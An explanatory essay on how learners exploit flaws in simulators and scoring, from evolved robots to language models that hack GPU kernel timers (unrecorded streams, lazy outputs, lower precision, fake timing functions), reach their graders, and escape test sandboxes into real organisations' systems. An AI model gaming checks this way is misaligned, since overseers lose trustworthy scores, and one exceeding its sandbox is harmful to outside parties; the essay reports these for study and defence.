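One controller from the noiseless simulator turned exactly 90 degrees every time, which let it circle the arena indefinitely and score well. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and ran into things because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

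Too much noise in the simulator led to a different exploit, in which the evolved controller depended on the noise. One lamp-seeking robot used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were barely lit, and neither signal was strong enough to move its wheel. In the simulator, the doubled noise regularly pushed both signals over the threshold together and drove the robot forwards. The real robot's sensors were less noisy, so the same network made it jitter from side to side and sometimes back into the wall.

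Developers now often use a broader version of the method, called domain randomization. They draw new values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor delay in each training episode, so a policy (the rule by which the robot chooses actions) has to work across the whole range of values. This removes the reward for any trick that needs one exact value, much as scoring circuits on five chips did.

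Randomisation does not stop agents from exploiting an error that is the same in every episode. Baker and colleagues randomised the number of players and boxes and the layout of the walls, and box surfing still emerged, because the faulty rule about forces applied in every game. When they reduced the randomisation, the agents reached fewer of the later strategies, so it had probably helped them reach box surfing by making their earlier skills more general. To remove the exploit through randomisation, Baker and colleagues would have had to vary the force rule itself, and if they had known to do that, they could have corrected the rule instead.

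### Policies that trust a wrong model

Robot researchers still encounter these problems, increasingly in simulators that are neural networks trained on recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators that accurately predicted held-out recordings of a four-legged robot but were useless for training. Policies trained by reinforcement learning fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the learned simulator, but in all 80 episodes when run in physics.

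The recordings had 10,000 rows of data and not one fall, so the network had no examples of falling to learn from. The policies' simulated states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy that the simulator's original developers had trained. This is much better evidence than an anecdote, because it includes the number of failures and compares the same policies in both settings. It doesn't establish whether training favored policies that exploited the errors or merely failed to select against them, though the distance from the data suggests that reward drew the policies away from it.

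A milder example comes from a robotic fish, whose simulator used a model of water that took little compute and was fitted to moderate swimming motions. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) reports that a policy with direct control of the motor commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The researchers therefore let the policy adjust only a few parameters of a fixed swimming rhythm, which kept it within the range where the model was reliable. They never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish, so it is unknown how badly it would have failed.

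Developers can also train the simulator against the policy. They usually fit a simulator by minimising its average error one step ahead on recorded data, but this does little to improve its accuracy in situations the recordings don't cover. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead proposes a contest in which one player looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. Sims did something similar by hand when he patched the bugs his creatures found.

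### Simulators that provide gradients

None of the learners described so far used derivatives of the simulator. A differentiable simulator exposes its errors to backpropagation. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the extent of this exposure depends on what the software differentiates. Some simulators return the derivative of the finite calculation the computer carried out. Others return the derivative of the equation the calculation was meant to solve, or of the continuous motion behind that equation.

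The Euler spring shows why this matters for exploits. If the weight starts at its rest position with a fixed speed, its initial energy is 1 (in suitable units) for every ω. After n steps the simulated energy is (1 + h²ω²)ⁿ. Its derivative with respect to ω is 2nh²ω(1 + h²ω²)ⁿ⁻¹, which is positive. If the score rewards energy, backpropagation through the executed steps will therefore stiffen the spring to make it vibrate faster, exploiting the error as Sims's swimmers did. In the continuous equation the energy stays at 1 for every ω, so the derivative is zero and training with it would leave the spring unchanged, even though the simulation being run has the same error.

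Collisions complicate this, because contact starts abruptly. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) points out that the contact gradient is zero while two objects are apart and can be wrong when they collide, and that most robot learning avoids simulator gradients. For Cheney's robots, a gradient would not have reflected the extra push from the floor until a cell had already sunk into it, whereas selection needed only one robot to get that push by chance.

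Developers often make contacts artificially soft to get smoother gradients, but this introduces error. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Bundled Contact Gradients* that softened contact has largely confined the resulting policies to simulation. They instead keep the contacts stiff and average the gradients from many slightly perturbed runs around each collision. Evolution strategies also average over perturbed runs, which helps them detect abrupt effects.

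When a policy trained with soft contacts fails on a real robot, it may have learned to expect the softness rather than to exploit it, just as settings tuned on one physical device can fail on another. The argument that gradients lead policies to exploit differentiable simulators therefore relies more on mathematics than on examples as clear as the twitching swimmers.

### How common the exploits are, and how far they reach

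Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions. People submit runs that went wrong in amusing ways, and nobody counts the runs in which nothing odd happened. The collection therefore shows that selection exploits many kinds of simulator bugs, but developers can't use it to estimate what share of training runs will have trouble. OpenAI wrote that agents exploit the environment or physics engine "quite often", which reflects wide experience but isn't a measurement.

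Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, counted simulator bugs by checking every physics step of robot benchmarks for objects that moved faster than the robot or gravity could explain. In one episode, a robot correctly placed a can in a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, used a fixed threshold to discard triangles as too small to be reliable, and small pieces of the basket's thin wall fell below it. The engine then calculated an overlap of about 2 centimetres between objects that were not touching, and removed the overlap at once by throwing the can.

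An error of this kind occurred in 40 of one model's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, and in 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. With a smaller threshold, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and the errors no longer occurred.

These figures measure how often a bug occurs, not how often a learner exploits one. This bug mostly hurt the robots' performance, and it also ruined the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning. Still, the flaw is in a popular engine and causes most failures on some tasks, so reinforcement learning in the same engine would run into it constantly. An object was also thrown in 19 successful episodes on those tasks, and sometimes the can happened to land back in the basket. If some kinds of throw reliably raised the score, training would reinforce them.

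A few exploits reached beyond the simulated world to the computer running it. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One student evolved a neural network whose output format allowed enormous coordinates. The network learned to open with a move extremely far away. Opponents that enlarged their stored board to include the move ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game. The software-repair search that deleted its test files is another example. Under a limit on processor time, the same system produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

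These programs affected real memory, files and running time, but through ordinary moves and instructions whose effects followed from how the software worked. None of the exploits depended on the host machine's voltage, temperature or electromagnetic surroundings, and the simulated scores gave no reward for sensing them, as Bird and Layzell would have predicted. Thompson's best circuit did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, but the Q*bert agent should score its million points on any computer that runs the same emulator from the same starting state, unless a rounding difference in its network changes one of its moves.

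## Reinforcement learning scored on real computers

A simulator can reward a learner only for effects that its program calculates. Language model developers now also use rewards measured on physical machines. If a model earns more reward when the program it writes takes less time to run, the score depends on anything that affects the chip's speed, including its temperature, the contents of its memory and the other programs running on it. Thompson's scores depended on his chip in much the same way.

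### Matrix multiplication tuned to one type of chip

Developers sometimes want the hardware to shape the result. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system trained to find faster ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). This operation takes up much of a neural network's running time. If each matrix is divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, the standard method needs 64 block multiplications, while a shortcut that Strassen published in 1969, applied twice, needs 49.

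AlphaTensor looked for such shortcuts by playing a game. The starting position is a three-dimensional array of numbers that describes the multiplication. Each move specifies one block multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the array, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The moves then form an algorithm that gives the right answer for every pair of matrices. Each move lowers the score by one point, so shorter algorithms score higher.

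Fawzi and colleagues adapted the algorithms to each chip by adding λb to the reward at the end of each successful game, where b is the negative of the algorithm's measured run time and λ sets how much speed counts. Their software turned the finished algorithm into code and timed it on 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, using either Nvidia's V100 GPU or Google's TPU v2, a processor designed for machine learning. AlphaTensor started with no knowledge of either chip, and the run time entered its training only as a number.

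*Optimizing Matrix Multiplication* reports that the best algorithm for the V100 had a median run time 8.5% shorter than the usual method's, and that the best for the TPU was 10.3% faster. The speed-ups varied by less than 0.4 percentage points over 200 repetitions, so the gains were real. Google DeepMind gives a range of 10–20%, probably because it includes other matrix sizes. An algorithm tuned to one chip did less well on the other.

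This adaptation was partly to software. Fawzi and colleagues report that the new algorithms needed as many multiplications as Strassen's shortcut and more additions, but were faster because the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, could merge the extra additions into efficient operations.

Like Thompson's circuits, AlphaTensor's algorithms were tailored to the chip they were tested on, but changing the chip affected only their speed. Their answers stayed correct because AlphaTensor had to reach the array of zeros before timing began. AlphaTensor also could not tamper with the clock, because it only chose moves, and the researchers' software wrote the code and timed it. A language model that writes the whole program has far more freedom.

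### Programs that finished after the timer stopped

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 tasks, each with a reference program. The goal is to write a faster kernel that gives the same results. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on these tasks with GRPO, a policy gradient method. The reward was the reference program's run time divided by the new program's, so a program that took half as long scored 2.

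GPU timings are noisy, so the team measured them with unusual care. Each candidate had a GPU to itself, because timings on a shared GPU varied much more, even when the other programs seemed to be using little of it. The reference and the candidate ran in random order, since whichever ran second could benefit from data already in fast memory. After each 30-minute test, the team divided the measurements into seven groups, discarded the result if the group averages differed too much, and otherwise used the median of those averages. If a program appeared more than three times as fast as the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, they tested it again on another GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two figures agreed within 10%.

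These precautions remove most of the reward for physical accidents, much as Thompson's use of five chips did. They did not stop programs from exploiting the timer, because a trick that produces a false timing on one GPU works equally well on a second.

A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench timed only the main stream. The model wrote programs that put the real work on extra streams, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still calculating. Of the 250 programs, 82 (32.8%) did this, and the average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt was not enough, so they made the main stream wait for all the others before recording the end time. After this and other repairs, the final average speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold.

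They describe three other exploits:

- Some programs returned an object that looked like an answer but did no calculation until the correctness check compared it with the reference, after the timer had stopped. Users of the published code noticed this one. The team now checks that the output is an ordinary array with its own memory before stopping the clock.
- Others reduced the size of the task, for example by processing fewer items than the reference did.
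- A third group stored results by memory address and returned an old answer when a new input appeared at the same address. This should fail the correctness check, but a few wrong answers were close enough to the right ones to pass.

The team also added a second language model, which inspected the code whenever the reward jumped and could consult a growing database of known exploits. They limited extreme rewards by subtracting the average, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result to between −1.5 and 1.5.

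Clipping weakens an exploit without removing its advantage. Suppose seven of eight programs run 1.1 times as fast as the reference, while the eighth manipulates the timer to show a 20-fold speed-up. The average is 3.46 and the standard deviation 6.25, so the exploit scores 2.65 and each of the other programs −0.38. Clipping lowers the exploit's score to 1.5, but it is still the only positive score, so training will make the exploit more likely and the other programs less likely.

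The 32.8% figure may not come from changes to the model's weights alone. Each prompt contained two earlier programs with their scores, and the selection favoured high scorers. A program with a false 18-fold speed-up was therefore likely to appear in later prompts, where the model could copy it. The study doesn't separate the effect of this selection from that of the policy gradient.

The final programs, tuned on Nvidia's A100, were also faster than the reference on four other Nvidia GPUs, with average speedups of 2.38x to 3.85x. Evolved circuits rarely transferred so well. A kernel runs within the digital abstraction, and most of what makes it fast, such as skipping needless multiplications, helps on any GPU.

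### How common timing exploits are

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined a language model with an evolutionary search over programs. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders could not reproduce them. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user found that some kernels had used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that the company admitted this had happened "in a number of cases", without giving a rate, and said that the system could find other exploits in the tasks too. The company strengthened its checks and timing software.

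*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) provides better figures. Its checks rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, or 14.5% of roughly 4,000 submissions. The four most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Kernels | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers, then converting the result back to pass the check | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions with ones that report shorter times | 134 | 3.3% |
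| Moving work to streams that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving correct results during the correctness check and replaying them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The most common exploit is to use lower-precision arithmetic. A correctness check has to accept small differences, because even a legitimate kernel may add numbers in a different order and round differently. Less accurate arithmetic is faster and can pass within that tolerance, so an agent can earn the reward by changing the number format in one line of code.

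The 32.8% figure comes from a model trained against a flawed timer, while the 14.5% figure covers all submissions by agents whose exploits the benchmark was designed to catch. The difference between them therefore does not show that exploits became rarer. Either method may also miss some exploits.

Other developers have encountered different tricks. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six, most of which avoid the work of writing a useful kernel. Some programs called the existing routine they were supposed to replace. Others ran a custom kernel and ignored its result, or defined one and never used it. To detect these tricks, the developers used a language model as a judge and a program that traces which parts of the code can run. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which reports training models with and without a check for hacking, describes such judges as imprecise and favours checks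 that execute the code.

Benchmark designers have also tried to make the score harder to game. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrects the reference times and adds hidden tests. Two language models then inspect the 453 kernels that still seem faster, looking for code that would fail on inputs outside the tests. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in software that serves a language model, and measures how long the whole system takes to produce its first and later tokens. The timing runs in a separate process that the kernel can't access. Moving work to another stream no longer improves the score, because the user's answer can't arrive until the work is finished.

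A correctly measured time can also reward the wrong thing. BlueDot describes a task from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, in which the agent must speed up a training script while keeping the resulting weights almost the same. The score is the logarithm of the script's run time in seconds. An agent can score very well by copying the finished weights into place instead of training them, because the script then does finish quickly.

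### A kernel that read leftover memory

The start-up Wafer found a kernel whose output depended on the state of the machine. The kernel requested more on-chip memory than was available, and version 6.4 of ROCm, AMD's GPU software, did not reject the request. The kernel then read memory beyond its allotted space, where the contents changed from run to run. It still passed a check that allowed small errors.

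The leftover data was not a declared input, so it counts as an inward side channel under the definition used for evolved circuits. But it appears to have acted only as noise. Wafer treats the case as a silent failure that the checks missed, and gives no sign that the leftover values improved the answers or that the model intended to read them. Layzell's circuits, by contrast, scored well because of the radio signal.

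Wafer responded by running each kernel more than once on the same input and requiring the outputs to match to the last bit. It also clears cached memory between timing runs, so that stale data is less likely to make a faulty kernel look consistent. Version 7 of ROCm refuses oversized requests. Comparing repeated runs is an easy general test for inward side channels, but it works only if the undeclared input changes between runs, so it would miss a program that depended on something constant, such as the GPU model.

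### Agents that can reach their own graders

Training can also use measurements other than timing. Developers train language models as agents that run commands and edit files to complete a task, then score them with a verifier, a program that inspects the result. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well through a loophole without doing the task as intended. NIST warns that developers who use reinforcement learning must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such solutions.

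In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Leading models could hack 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. The researchers point out that such loopholes also corrupt the training signal when developers use the tasks for reinforcement learning. They propose strengthening the verifiers through a loop of attacks and repairs instead of patching each task by hand.

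A high rate of hacking can reflect badly written tasks as well as the model's tendencies. In *EvilGenie* (2025), agents solve programming problems and can see the files that test their solutions. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, and in some of these the tests accepted only one arbitrary choice among several valid answers. An agent could hardly pass them without copying the expected answers into its program or changing the tests. Agents hacked much more often on the ambiguous problems than on the rest.

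An agent with internet access may be able to look up answers instead of tampering with the verifier. The coding-software company Cursor studied agents that retrieved published solutions to benchmark problems. In the study, the score of one model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor recommends restricting what agents can access during a test.

Hacking rates also differ greatly between models. The security start-up Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan defines hacking broadly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which overstepped its task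 but did not deceive any measurement. Earlier in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

These tests show that finished models can find exploits, but not that training rewarded them for it. There is less evidence about the training of such agents. *Section 4b*, a digest of Anthropic's system card (safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a program that sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which internal signals associated with deception or reward hacking were unusually strong. In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, and in another it got around a browser's restrictions to run system commands.

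### Test environments connected to the real world

A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep an agent's commands from affecting anything outside it. If the sandbox has a gap, an agent pursuing a score can act on other people's computers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions the best-known case, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

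Sometimes evaluators create the gap by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found that in all four cases the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, and sometimes they tried to stop. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. The false description of the environment therefore does not fully explain the behaviour.

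The AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test that asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Less serious cases came from ordinary evaluations and Anthropic's internal use of its models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government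 agencies. Anthropic judged the effects on the outside world minimal, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

How often this happens during training is harder to judge. Anthropic's search for further incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement-learning environments. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate review of recent evaluations, which found several sandbox errors that models had used, but none that led to a compromise of outside systems. Serious cases therefore seem rare relative to the number of runs, at least at Anthropic, while minor sandbox errors are more common.

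These incidents show that designers can overlook routes out of a test environment. Most happened in evaluations, where no score updates the weights, so they do not show that reward caused the behaviour. But if a training environment had the same gap, and using it helped an agent finish its task, training would reward the agent for using it.

### Outputs and the network's own computation

In all these cases the model wrote something, such as a kernel, a command or a web request, and other software executed it. A stream that the timer does not measure is an undeclared effect of the program, but the program itself is a declared output of the network. Policy gradient can therefore reinforce the whole exploit.

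The closest analogue to Layzell's radio would be a network whose calculations had a physical effect as the processor ran them, such as a change in power use or memory traffic, that raised the reward without passing through the network's text. None of the studies and incident reports described here contains such a case, but this is only weak evidence that it never happens, because none of them tested for it. The monitors read code and transcripts, where such an effect would not appear.

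Such an effect usually has little chance to matter, because the network runs on one set of machines and the programs it writes typically run on another. Li and colleagues found that other programs on the same GPU disturbed their timings, which suggests a possible exception. If a network ran on the GPU that was timing its kernels, its own activity could change the reward. The ratio would rise if that activity slowed the reference program more than the new one. The team gave each test its own GPU to reduce noise, which also prevents this interference.

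Even on a shared GPU, policy gradient would not push the weights directly towards such interference, though selection among whole trained models could favour it. Developers could check for this by comparing the rewards of networks that produce identical text. If one network regularly earned more, something other than its outputs would have to be the cause.
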